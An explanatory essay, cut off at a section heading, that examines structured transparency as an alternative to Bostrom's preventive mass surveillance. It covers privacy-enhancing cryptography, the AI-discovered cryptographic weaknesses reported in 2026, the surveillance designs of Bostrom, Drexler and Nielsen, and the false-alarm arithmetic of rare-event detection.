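# Structured transparency as an alternative to preventive mass surveillance

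## The problem and the tools

Structured transparency is an approach to handling sensitive information in which a system's designers decide beforehand who may learn what, when they may learn it and what they may do with it. They then build the system to reveal the needed information and hide the rest. The secret ballot is an old example, since it lets the public learn the count without learning how anyone voted. Newer versions use cryptography, automated screening and rules that divide control among several parties. Researchers have suggested them for medical research, smart electricity meters and credit scoring, and for the far more ambitious task of watching a whole population for signs of an attack that could kill millions.

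If a future technology made mass killing cheap and easy, states might decide they had to watch everyone all the time to stop the few who would use it. Surveillance on that scale would give enormous power to whoever ran it. Structured transparency is a possible alternative, but only if the system can find the danger and resist people who want to use it for something else.

### Why a state might want to watch everyone

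*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts with a counterfactual about nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

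Secrecy would have failed because Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the idea, and scientists abroad would find it on their own anyway. Banning the materials would hardly work better, since metal is everywhere and broken glass would lie around for years. The remaining option is to watch people, which in Bostrom's description means networks of paid informants, frequent police raids on private homes, continuous digital monitoring, and perhaps execution on the spot for possessing the wrong objects. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

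Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity doesn't know a ball's colour before drawing it and cannot put it back. So far the balls have been white or grey. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

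The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it stands. States cannot reliably stop a small group on their territory from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose it. No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

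Ordinary law enforcement would not be enough, because the threat of punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die in the attack. A society cannot live with such failures of deterrence when the weapon is a black ball, though it can with ordinary weapons, because each failure kills a limited number of people.

An example with invented numbers shows how reliable preventive policing, which stops an act before it happens, would have to be. Suppose that one person in a hundred million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or 80 people in a world of eight billion, and that each of them tries once. If the police stop any given attempt with 99 per cent reliability, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 per cent. Halving the number of such people, by better psychiatric care or any other means, lowers that chance only to 33 per cent, whereas raising the reliability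 to 99.9 per cent lowers it to about 8 per cent. This is why Bostrom's standard for preventive policing is surveillance and interception good enough to make the act "virtually impossible". Since nobody knows in advance who the 80 are, the surveillance has to cover everyone, in every country.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Not every black ball calls for watching individuals. For a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, he recommends better ways of settling international disputes. He sees a place for narrower measures even against easy mass destruction, such as background checks on staff in some laboratories, or a rule that a few closely monitored firms make synthetic DNA for everyone else. But these protect only against dangers that somebody has already identified. He thinks a general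 capacity to deal with any black ball would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which he sketches under the name "High-tech Panopticon".

Bostrom concedes that this would itself be dangerous, because a state that can stop any small group from doing a forbidden thing can also stop dissidents. He calls this risk "turnkey totalitarianism". Once the machinery exists, a later government could easily use it for repression, whatever its builders intended. As a remedy, he suggests structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to consent before the system ran, and each official would receive only the information she needed for her decision. With some "fancy cryptographic footwork", he writes, such a system might do its official job very well and yet be "somewhat resistant" to other uses. He does not work out a design.

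### What structured transparency means

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) give the fullest account of structured transparency in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, and credit the engineer Eric Drexler with the name. They define a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, fixed in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge.

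Structured transparency builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity. She argues that people mainly want their information to flow in ways that suit the setting in which they gave it, rather than to be kept private altogether. A patient expects her diagnosis to reach a specialist but would be appalled if the same information reached her employer. Trask and colleagues adopt this notion of an appropriate flow, but they ask how to enforce one and leave aside which flows are appropriate.

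The 2020 paper lists three obstacles, and a 2024 revision adds a fourth, the edit problem. The revision also adopts the term "recursive enforcement" for what the earlier text mostly calls "recursive oversight".

The most basic difficulty is the copy problem. Someone who shares information loses control of it, because the recipient can keep it, pass it on or use it for another purpose, restrained only by law or conscience. The bundling problem makes this worse, since people often cannot share one fact without sharing others. A driver's licence shown at a bar proves the holder's age but also discloses a name and address, and the birth date would not be credible if separated from the rest of the card. The edit problem affects the recipient instead, because whoever holds a record can alter it before passing it on, as a tenant might alter a bank statement before sending it to a landlord. The obvious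 remedy for these problems is a trusted overseer, but this leads to the recursive enforcement problem. The overseer needs to see all the information to check it, and so becomes another party who could misuse it and who needs an overseer in turn.

A national surveillance archive would have all four problems. It would be a copy of people's data, and it would store evidence of a plot together with unrelated private messages. An official could plant evidence in it, and an inspector checking whether analysts were abusing it would need the same access as the analysts.

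Against these problems Trask and colleagues set five components. Not every system needs every one of them.

| Component | What it secures | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Someone can process information without seeing it | The post office carries a sealed envelope |
| Output privacy | The recipient of a result cannot work back to the hidden inputs | A teacher announces the class average, and no pupil can deduce another's mark |
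| Input verification | The information really comes from the right source | A signature on a cheque |
| Output verification | The processing followed the agreed rules | An auditor traces a company's payments |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | A safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys |

With paper records, privacy and verification conflict, because an auditor checks payments by reading them. The case for structured transparency is that digital tools reduce this conflict. According to *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), combining these tools would let small actors audit information they cannot access themselves. If that works at scale, it is the most important property for surveillance, because a court or a civil liberties group could then check an intelligence agency without seeing the data the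 agency holds. Cruder forms already exist. A sniffer dog, for example, can clear a suitcase without revealing what is in it.

The framework has two limits that matter a great deal for preventing catastrophe. Trask and colleagues acknowledge one of them, which is that their tools can enforce an information flow but cannot make it a good one. Someone could train a model on perfectly encrypted data about people's online behaviour and still use it to manipulate them. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" and leave the question "Ideal for whom?" to others.

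The other limit is that a system can hide everything except the danger only if somebody has specified what the danger looks like, as a list, a rule or a trained model. This target definition is easy to write for a known pathogen, but no list can include Bostrom's hardest case, a technology that nobody has thought of yet. Structured transparency therefore best suits the narrower measures that he regards as partial protection. To serve his general purpose, it would need a target definition as loose as "preparations for mass murder by any means", which would restore much of the discretion that the design was meant to remove.

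### How the tools work

Private set intersection is a protocol that lets two parties learn which entries their lists share and nothing about the others. Suppose a company has a list of customers and an agency has a list of suspects. Swapping the lists would expose everyone on them. The two sides could first apply a hash function, which turns each name or phone number into a fixed, random-looking number. This adds little protection, because anyone can hash every phone number in the country and look up the results. To prevent such lookups, each side adds its own secret.

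Here is an example with small numbers, using arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The company's two customers hash to 2 and 5, and the agency's two suspects hash to 2 and 7, so the lists share the entry 2. The company chooses the secret exponent 3 and sends 8 (2³) and 10 (the remainder of 5³ = 125). The agency chooses the secret exponent 5 and sends 9 (the remainder of 2⁵ = 32) and 17 (the remainder of 7⁵ = 16,807). Each side then raises the other's numbers to its own exponent, which turns the company's 8 and 10 into 16 and 19, and the agency's 9 and 17 into 16 and 14. The shared entry becomes 16 in both lists, revealing the match, because (2³)⁵ and (2⁵)³ both equal 2¹⁵. The 19 and the 14 match nothing and stay masked.

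With a modulus of 23, anybody could find the exponents by trying them all. Real systems make this infeasible by using numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent construction on an elliptic curve. However, masking doesn't limit what goes into the lists. An agency that entered every citizen as a suspect would learn the company's entire customer list, and the company would see only a longer column of masked numbers. To prevent that, somebody else has to approve the entries, such as a court that signs each one.

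Secure multi-party computation extends the idea from matching lists to almost any calculation. Several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. For example, three hospitals have seen 4, 7 and 2 cases of a rare illness and want to learn only the total. They work modulo 100. The hospital with 4 cases splits that number into three random-looking pieces, 31, 55 and 18, which add up to 104, or 4 modulo 100. It keeps the 31 and sends one of the other pieces to each of its partners. The others split 7 into 62, 20 and 25, and 2 into 12, 40 and 50, and distribute the pieces likewise. Each hospital then adds up the three pieces it holds. The results are 5, 15 and 93, which add up to 113, or 13 modulo 100, the correct total.

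No hospital has seen another's count, so input privacy has held. But two hospitals together can subtract their own counts from the total of 13 to find the third, so output privacy has failed. Splitting a decryption key can also serve flow governance. If a court, an agency and an ombudsman each hold one piece, none of them can open a file alone. Splitting works only if the parties don't collude, so three offices that answer to the same minister would give poor protection.

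Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that it cannot read. RSA, a cipher from the 1970s, already allows this for multiplication. A toy version encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. A server that multiplies 8 by 27 gets 216, which leaves a remainder of 18, the encrypted form of 6. The server has multiplied 2 by 3 without decrypting either number. Modern schemes handle addition as well, and with both operations a server can in principle run any calculation, but slowly. Trask and colleagues describe the computation as heavy even for fairly simple tasks, whereas multi-party computation needs less computing but many more messages between the parties.

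A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, someone proves to a friend who cannot tell red from green that two balls are different colours. The friend hides the balls behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. Someone who sees the colours can always answer correctly, while someone who is guessing has a one-in-two chance each round and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After enough correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red. Digital versions use numbers instead of balls. Combined with a digital signature from the licensing office, they let a driver at a bar prove that she is over eighteen without revealing anything else on her licence. The proof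 cannot correct a record that was false when the office signed it.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs known code on data the machine's owner cannot read. Before sending anything, a user requests a signed fingerprint of the enclave's program and checks that it matches the program she agreed to. Computing in an enclave is much faster than homomorphic encryption, but users must trust the manufacturer, which installs the signing keys, and trust that the seal holds. In 2018 researchers published an attack called Foreshadow, which extracted secrets from Intel's enclaves, including the keys used to sign the fingerprints.

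Differential privacy protects the people behind a published statistic by adding calibrated noise. In the simplest form, a survey asks an embarrassing question and each respondent secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes therefore say yes three times in four, and the others say it one time in four. A single yes proves very little, but if 30 per cent of all answers are yes, the true share is about 10 per cent. Under the formal definition, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. In the coin survey that factor is 3, so ε is about 1.1.

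Differential privacy is the wrong tool for finding an attacker, since it hides individuals by design. Trask and colleagues distinguish information flows meant to reveal a general trend from those meant to pinpoint one fact or person. Differential privacy can let health officials follow an epidemic, or let the public learn how often a monitoring system raises an alarm, but it can't produce the alarm itself, which has to identify a person.

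### What the tools rest on

Splitting numbers into random pieces and adding noise do not rely on unproven mathematics. If the parties do not collude and the randomness is real, no amount of computing power can undo them. Most of the other tools depend on problems that mathematicians believe, but have not proved, to be hard. The masks in private set intersection are secure only while nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which means working back from 2 and 8 to the exponent 3, but with huge numbers. Many systems use a version of this problem based on elliptic curves, which gives the same strength with shorter keys. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Most practical homomorphic encryption depends on the difficulty of finding certain short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. So do the main "post-quantum" standards,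 which the US standards agency NIST released in 2024 to withstand future quantum computers.

Cryptographers believe such problems are hard because people have long tried and failed to solve them, and in 2026 AI systems began trying too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

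On 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American AI companies had told the US government of discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods at once. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always existed because they lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027.

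Neither the government nor the companies have publicly named an affected algorithm or assumption. The two companies said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to some papers on lattices that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Those papers describe a quantum attack on certain "structured" lattices, which have extra regularity that makes them faster to use. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), that attack would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe.

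The rest is informed guessing. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", because the NSA tells operators to look for such curves, and for the related pairing-based cryptography, while still accepting RSA and larger curves as a stopgap. SMBlog reads the advice similarly and takes the tolerance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. The inference is plausible but not firm, because the NSA presents its list as examples of algorithms that its existing rules already left unapproved. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who says he was briefed, gave a broader warning. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography."

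If Valsorda is right, some of the tools for structured transparency will need rebuilding. Private set intersection commonly runs on 256-bit elliptic curves, and many of the most compact zero-knowledge proofs use pairings. Engineers can replace both with larger curves for now, or with lattices, but the replacements are usually slower or larger.

On 4 December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to invent zero-knowledge proofs, responded to the government's announcement with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She argued that the foundations of cryptography are not crumbling, that the field has always grown stronger under attack, and that AI is a new tool for testing old assumptions and building better systems. She wants careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use, but she opposes slowing the research because nobody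 can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest as co-founder of a firm that sells homomorphic encryption, but the history of the field supports her argument.

Her argument is strongest for systems that can change their encryption and weaker for data that somebody has already recorded. In the toy example, an eavesdropper who stored the company's masked numbers and later learned to compute the exponent 3 could unmask every customer, even years after the company had adopted a better method. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material in the hope of reading it later. SMBlog notes that most people need not share this fear, because few will care who reads their shopping history in 75 years. But a system that monitored a whole population would also record people's politics, health and friends, and a government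 could use those records against them for as long as they lived.

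## Designs for monitoring a whole population

Bostrom's sketch of total surveillance, the High-tech Panopticon, is deliberately sinister. He gives its parts Orwellian names as a reminder of how else people could use them, and he offers the details only as an illustration. Eric Drexler and the physicist Michael Nielsen have since asked whether a society could have the protection without giving the watchers so much power.

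### A camera around every neck

In Bostrom's vignette, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. People may take it off only where other sensors can monitor them instead, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI then uses hand movements, nearby objects and other cues to classify what the wearer is doing.

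If the AI finds something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag and ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Only the few who carry on after repeated warnings are arrested. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other software and other people monitor the officers for signs of abuse.

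These safeguards are weak by the standards of structured transparency. Encrypting the upload protects it from eavesdroppers, but Bostrom doesn't mention any protection against whoever runs the servers. Blurring a person's face does little to hide their identity when the clip includes their voice and living room. The officers have overseers, but the overseers must see what the officers see, and nobody outside the system can check either group.

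Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output if the price fell to around US$140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion. He meant this as a threshold, and AI has since brought the price closer to it. In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, that AI could process the footage of all 100 million surveillance cameras in America for $30 billion a year. He assumed one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units in which AI models handle data) per frame and ten cents per million tokens.

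That comes to about $315 per camera. One frame every ten seconds would miss most hand movements, and one every second would cost about $3,150. But Patel says a given level of AI capability gets ten times cheaper each year. If that continues, even the faster version will cost less than $140 within two years. Cameras are getting cheaper too. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, says its body cameras cost $70, according to 404 Media's *Larry Ellison’s AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here*. These figures leave out storage, data transmission and the officers' wages, so the true total is uncertain, but cost probably won't protect anyone from this kind of surveillance for long.

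Bostrom adds that at $140 the system might pay for itself, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so save money on police, courts and prisons. Those savings come from repurposing the system to fight ordinary crime, so a narrow version that hid everything except preparations for mass murder would forgo them. A government that built the narrow version would therefore have a permanent financial reason to widen it.

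### A jury of one hundred

Bostrom suggests a more original design in a footnote. When the AI flags a clip, it could anonymize the clip and send it to 100 random citizens, who would have a duty to watch it and vote on whether it deserves investigation. If at least ten voted yes, the authorities would receive the original clip, with identities. This would spread authority far more widely than splitting it among a few offices, and a minister could not easily pressure jurors who had just been picked at random.

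How well this filter works depends on how often the jurors make mistakes. If each one wrongly votes yes on an innocent clip with probability *p*, and they err independently, the chance of exactly *k* yes votes is C(100, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of 100. The authorities see the clip if at least ten jurors vote yes, so the chance that they see it is the sum of these probabilities from *k* = 10 to *k* = 100. That chance is about 3 per cent if jurors have a 5 per cent error rate, and about 55 per cent if they have a 10 per cent error rate.

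A threshold of 20 votes would cut that 55 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but it would also miss more real plots. If a real plot is so subtle that only one juror in five recognizes it, the clip goes forward 99.8 per cent of the time under the ten-vote rule but only 54 per cent of the time under the twenty-vote rule.

The assumption that jurors err independently is also optimistic. A clip of someone brewing beer at home may look like illicit chemistry to many jurors. Shared prejudice is worse. If a tenth of the population finds a harmless religious practice suspicious, juries will forward about half the clips that show it. Even when a jury doesn't forward a clip, a hundred strangers will have seen inside the worshipper's home.

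### Keeping people away from the raw data

Drexler's main protection applies before any person sees anything. *Security without Dystopia* (2024), an essay in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, sketches a system for detecting domestic threats such as hijackings, bombs and bioterrorism. AI inside a security boundary has access to rich sources of information and may follow any clue, but it can report only specific "threat-identifiers" to the outside. Human investigators may then ask a limited number of questions about that case only. Substantial evidence of a serious threat allows wider access, which Drexler compares to issuing a subpoena. The people who decide whether to act receive only the information relevant to that decision.

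Several mechanisms would enforce these limits. A query budget caps the number of questions, and a filter rejects types of questions that aren't allowed. Time windows can open recent records to investigators while sealing old ones, or delay the release of sensitive information until overseers need it for a later review. Multi-key permissions require several parties to agree before anyone takes a sensitive step. Overseers can also withdraw access after it has been abused.

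A query budget can stop an agency from trawling through the whole population. In a country of 50 million people, an agency limited to 10,000 searches a year would need 5,000 years to look at everyone. But the budget may not stop targeted abuse, because a government that wanted to break an opposition party might need only a few hundred well-chosen searches. Preventing that depends on the filter and on who holds the keys.

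Drexler's design restricts what people learn from the AI but lets the AI read almost everything. Homomorphic encryption is far too slow for continuous video of billions of people, so hiding the raw data from the operators would realistically depend on secure enclaves and on trusting their manufacturers. A later government might also unseal the sealed records, so destroying the keys after a fixed period would be safer. Drexler lists complexity, reliability and trust as problems that grow with a system's size, and he presents his design as a direction for research.

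Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asked whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to do most science. He called this "provably beneficial surveillance" and suggested it as a counterpart to proposals for provably safe AI, which he thought would fail if bad actors built their own AI. He used "provable" to mean mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards everywhere else.

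Nielsen was hopeful because few people had tried to improve surveillance regimes. Most have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among actors with different motives, and have often faced no effective competition, so he inferred that some obvious improvements are still available. He also observed that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, but that companies like Apple seem to have done individuals surprisingly little harm. He acknowledges that Apple doesn't have the power of life and death over him, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

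Nielsen's more recent essay, *Which Future?* (2026), is more guarded. He points out that surveillance has played an important part in making fire, aviation, nuclear technology and biology safer, but that it also gives the watchers power over the watched. He wants systems that protect the rights of several parties through their technical design, or even through the laws of nature, because a trusted authority is a single point of failure. He writes that this is not possible "with current understanding", but he finds some leads promising, including encrypted screening of DNA orders and nuclear inspections based on physical zero-knowledge proofs.

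Nearly all of these examples involve monitoring smoke, aircraft, genetic sequences or warheads rather than people. A smoke detector works because fire produces smoke and most other household activities don't. People who plan mass murder produce no signal as distinctive as smoke, and they can change their behaviour once they know what the detector responds to.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the people whom no threat of punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. Suppose all of them are plotting, and the AI wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless people. A single check of the world's population would flag 8 million innocent people. Even if the AI caught every plotter, only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine.

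An error rate of 0.1 per cent would be remarkably good for software that tries to infer intentions from video. Detecting a solid object is much easier, yet 404 Media describes AI weapon detectors in schools that have flagged notebooks and missed weapons.

Bostrom predicts that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He does not endorse this, but the ratio can serve as an outer limit on the false alarms people would accept. With 8,000 plotters in a population of 8 billion, it would allow 800,000 innocent prisoners, which means a false positive rate of at most 1 in 10,000 if the system judged each person once. If it checked everybody every day for a year, the rate per check could be no higher than about 1 in 3.7 million to stay within the same total.

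| False positive rate per check | Innocent people flagged in one check | Innocent people flagged at least once in a year of daily checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 2.4 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 290 million |
| 1 in 3.7 million | 2,200 | 800,000 |

The last column assumes that a person who sets off a false alarm one day is no more likely to set one off the next. In practice, false alarms would cluster on the same people. A chemistry teacher, or a farmer who buys a lot of fertilizer, might set off the system every week while most people never did. This clustering would put fewer people under suspicion, but it would make life much worse for those people.

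A system that detects 99.9 per cent of plotters still misses 8 out of 8,000, and in Bostrom's scenario each of those 8 can destroy a city. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000, the system would need about a 99.9987 per cent chance of stopping each one. Operators can usually catch more plotters by making a detector more sensitive, but it then also flags more innocent people.

The system might still work, because a false alarm need not end in prison. In Bostrom's vignette, the first response may be a question over the tag's loudspeaker. Asking these questions would take a small force for the whole planet. If 8 million people a day each needed a ten-minute conversation, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them all.

 

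The harder problem is that a plotter can lie for ten minutes, and officers who find a thousand harmless people for every dangerous one will come to expect a harmless explanation.

American banks already produce alarms on this scale. McKenzie says in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that they and other firms send about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, which reads almost none of them. Yet agents of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, run about a million queries a year on the same database. Cheap AI could now read every report, but that would not make the reports more accurate.

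Encryption does not change these figures, because a classifier that runs in an enclave or on encrypted data is at best as accurate as it would be on plain video. Cryptography can limit how much each false alarm exposes, if the follow-up also happens in stages. Suppose the 8 million innocent people's clips first go to Bostrom's juries in anonymous form, and each juror errs 5 per cent of the time. The juries would forward about 226,000 clips, and the authorities would never learn the names of the other 7.8 million people. A judge might then use a key to release a name, and the authorities would need further evidence to search that person's messages or home.

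The juries would also improve the odds to about 28 innocent people for every plotter, if they recognized every real plot and their mistakes were independent of the AI's. That gain comes from the second look, which would take 800 million viewings each round, or one for every ten people on Earth.

Drexler's query budget has the same problem. If investigators faced 8 million alarms and could follow up only 1 million, chosen at random, they would reach about 1,000 of the 8,000 plotters. A budget tight enough to prevent trawling is therefore safe only with a very accurate detector. Bostrom mentions that tagging only a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would also reduce the numbers. If the list held all 8,000 plotters and 800,000 other people, a check with a 0.1 per cent error rate would flag just 800 innocent people. But somebody would have to compile the list, and any plotter who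 wasn't on it would go unwatched.

### Who decides what counts as danger

All these calculations depend on a workable definition of the target, which is hard to write for a danger that nobody has thought of yet. Recent AI makes this objection weaker than it was in 2019. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) notes that people can now ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language and get answers. An operator could ask whether anyone seems to be preparing to kill a large number of people. Drexler's separation of a broad search from a narrow report would fit such a question well.

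It would be hard to test how well an AI detects people plotting to use a weapon that nobody has used before, because there are no past cases from which to measure how many plotters it misses. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the operators ran the approved model, but not that the model identifies danger correctly. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković suggests reducing this uncertainty by mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can find the dangerous ones. Such a map would help people define what the AI should look for, but its keepers would have to guard it because it would also help anyone looking for a weapon.

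The need to respond quickly makes the difficulty worse. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how to turn a laboratory's new result into a weapon, which might leave only hours or days to respond. The operators would need to change the target definition immediately, but requiring several keyholders to approve changes is partly meant to slow them down. One compromise would be an emergency definition that lapses after a week unless every keyholder renews it. It is doubtful that keyholders would dare to refuse during a panic.

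The ease of changing the definition also makes the system powerful. An operator who can ask about bombs in plain English can ask about protest banners just as easily. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) compares AI surveillance to speed cameras that could enforce any rule and fine people on the spot, and warns of "profound chilling effects" on democracy and social progress. The cryptography works equally well for any definition, including one that outlaws a church, but Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that almost everyone condemns.

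Publishing the definition of what the system searches for would let citizens check it, but would also tell plotters what to avoid and, in the worst case, how to make the weapon. The operators could instead publish a digital fingerprint of the definition, which would let citizens detect any change without seeing the contents. Judges or opposition politicians would still have to read the new version and be free to reject it. The fingerprint would offer very little protection in a state where one party appoints all the reviewers.

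In Bostrom's worst cases, every state would need a system for controlling its population. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. It points out that states caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's definition of devastation, such as the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people. A global state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reason to hunt down dissenters. The essay favors technological defenses such as better vaccines and protective equipment, which work even when nobody knows who the attacker is. This is a good answer to many pandemics but a poor one to easily made nuclear weapons, for which the essay suggests blast-resistant buildings and living further apart.

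Surveillance might even create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković argues that creeping totalitarianism would radicalize more people, which would seem to justify more surveillance, in a vicious circle. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel can't show how large the effect would be, but its importance depends on how good the system is. If surveillance doubled the number of plotters from 8,000 to 16,000, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss only 16. A system that stopped half of them would miss 8,000, as many as there would be without surveillance.

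### Letting everyone watch everyone

Structured transparency is meant to make watchers less dangerous by limiting what they see. In his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, the writer David Brin proposed instead that citizens be able to watch the police and politicians as closely as the police and politicians watched them. An online essay with the same title applies this idea to Bostrom's black balls. If somebody discovered how to make a species-ending virus with common equipment, other biotech workers could see who had read about the method, who seemed unusually moody and who had gone to the laboratory at three in the morning. They might stop an attack even if every government had failed to notice the threat. The advantage over Drexler's design is that nobody has to define the danger beforehand.

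Readers of the essay raised serious objections. One expected governments to build only half the system, putting ordinary people on view and exempting the powerful on national security grounds. The author replied that a half-built version should be undone completely, but the people who benefited from it would have the power to refuse. Another reader pointed out that watching the police achieves little while the police have all the guns, and that a mob can persecute a minority in full public view. Equal access to the data would also not give everyone an equal ability to analyse it. A further objection draws on Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. If people can prove how they voted, others can pay or punish them for it, so full openness would destroy the secret ballot.

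Mutual openness has a worse flaw when weapons are easy to make. If everybody can watch a biologist work, so can the apocalyptic residual, and they will learn the method. Structured transparency at least allows a society to keep the method secret.

### Building in calm or in a crisis

Even a system that worked perfectly could do harm because, as Bostrom notes, it might inspire others to build surveillance systems without the same democratic safeguards. They could easily copy the cameras and classifier, which do the watching, and leave out the keys, budgets and redaction, which only restrict it. The resulting system would be cheaper and faster, and American agencies have already done without privacy layers in some of their intelligence databases. Authoritarian states hardly need a democracy's example, though, and it would mainly give their surveillance respectability. China already has over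 600 million surveillance cameras, according to Schneier on Security.

Bostrom's best argument for going ahead anyway is that a well-intentioned project started in a calm period might pre-empt a more dangerous one that a frightened government would otherwise throw together in a crisis. It could then lower the risk of totalitarianism even though it carried some risk itself. Nielsen gives this argument some support when he observes that societies are already sliding into surveillance in response to crises, often under regimes designed by law enforcement or other powerful bodies.

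Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 per cent chance that a disaster drives a government to total surveillance, and a 50 per cent chance that a system built in such haste ends in tyranny. The risk of tyranny by this route is then 15 per cent. Building the system calmly in advance makes its existence certain, so it helps only if it brings the total risk of tyranny below 15 per cent. That total has to include the risk from what the frightened government would do with the finished system if the same disaster struck.

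Bostrom considers building the system and leaving it mostly switched off, but he accepts that even on standby it would risk turnkey totalitarianism. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory home cameras that officials activate only with a warrant and use scrupulously for many years, until a worse government inherits them. Bostrom replies that the extra risk might be worth accepting for protection against easy mass destruction.

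The pre-emption argument is more convincing as a case for researching these systems than for installing them. Engineers can build and attack query budgets, split keys and encrypted screening on narrow problems without making anyone wear a camera, and a government in a crisis would then have a better design available. But a full system would take many years to build, and Bostrom's worst case allows only days. A system that had been designed but not built would come too late to stop the first attack, though the design might influence what governments built afterwards.

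## Sniffer dogs: a search that reveals one fact

A police officer who opens a bag to check for a bomb sees everything the owner packed. A trained dog can sometimes check for explosives from outside, and if it smells none, the officer lets the owner go without seeing the contents. Trask and colleagues give the bomb-sniffing dog as an existing example of structured transparency. The example is useful because American judges have argued for four decades about searches that reveal a single fact, and because police records and experiments show how often the dogs are wrong.

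### Garfinkel's case for better searches

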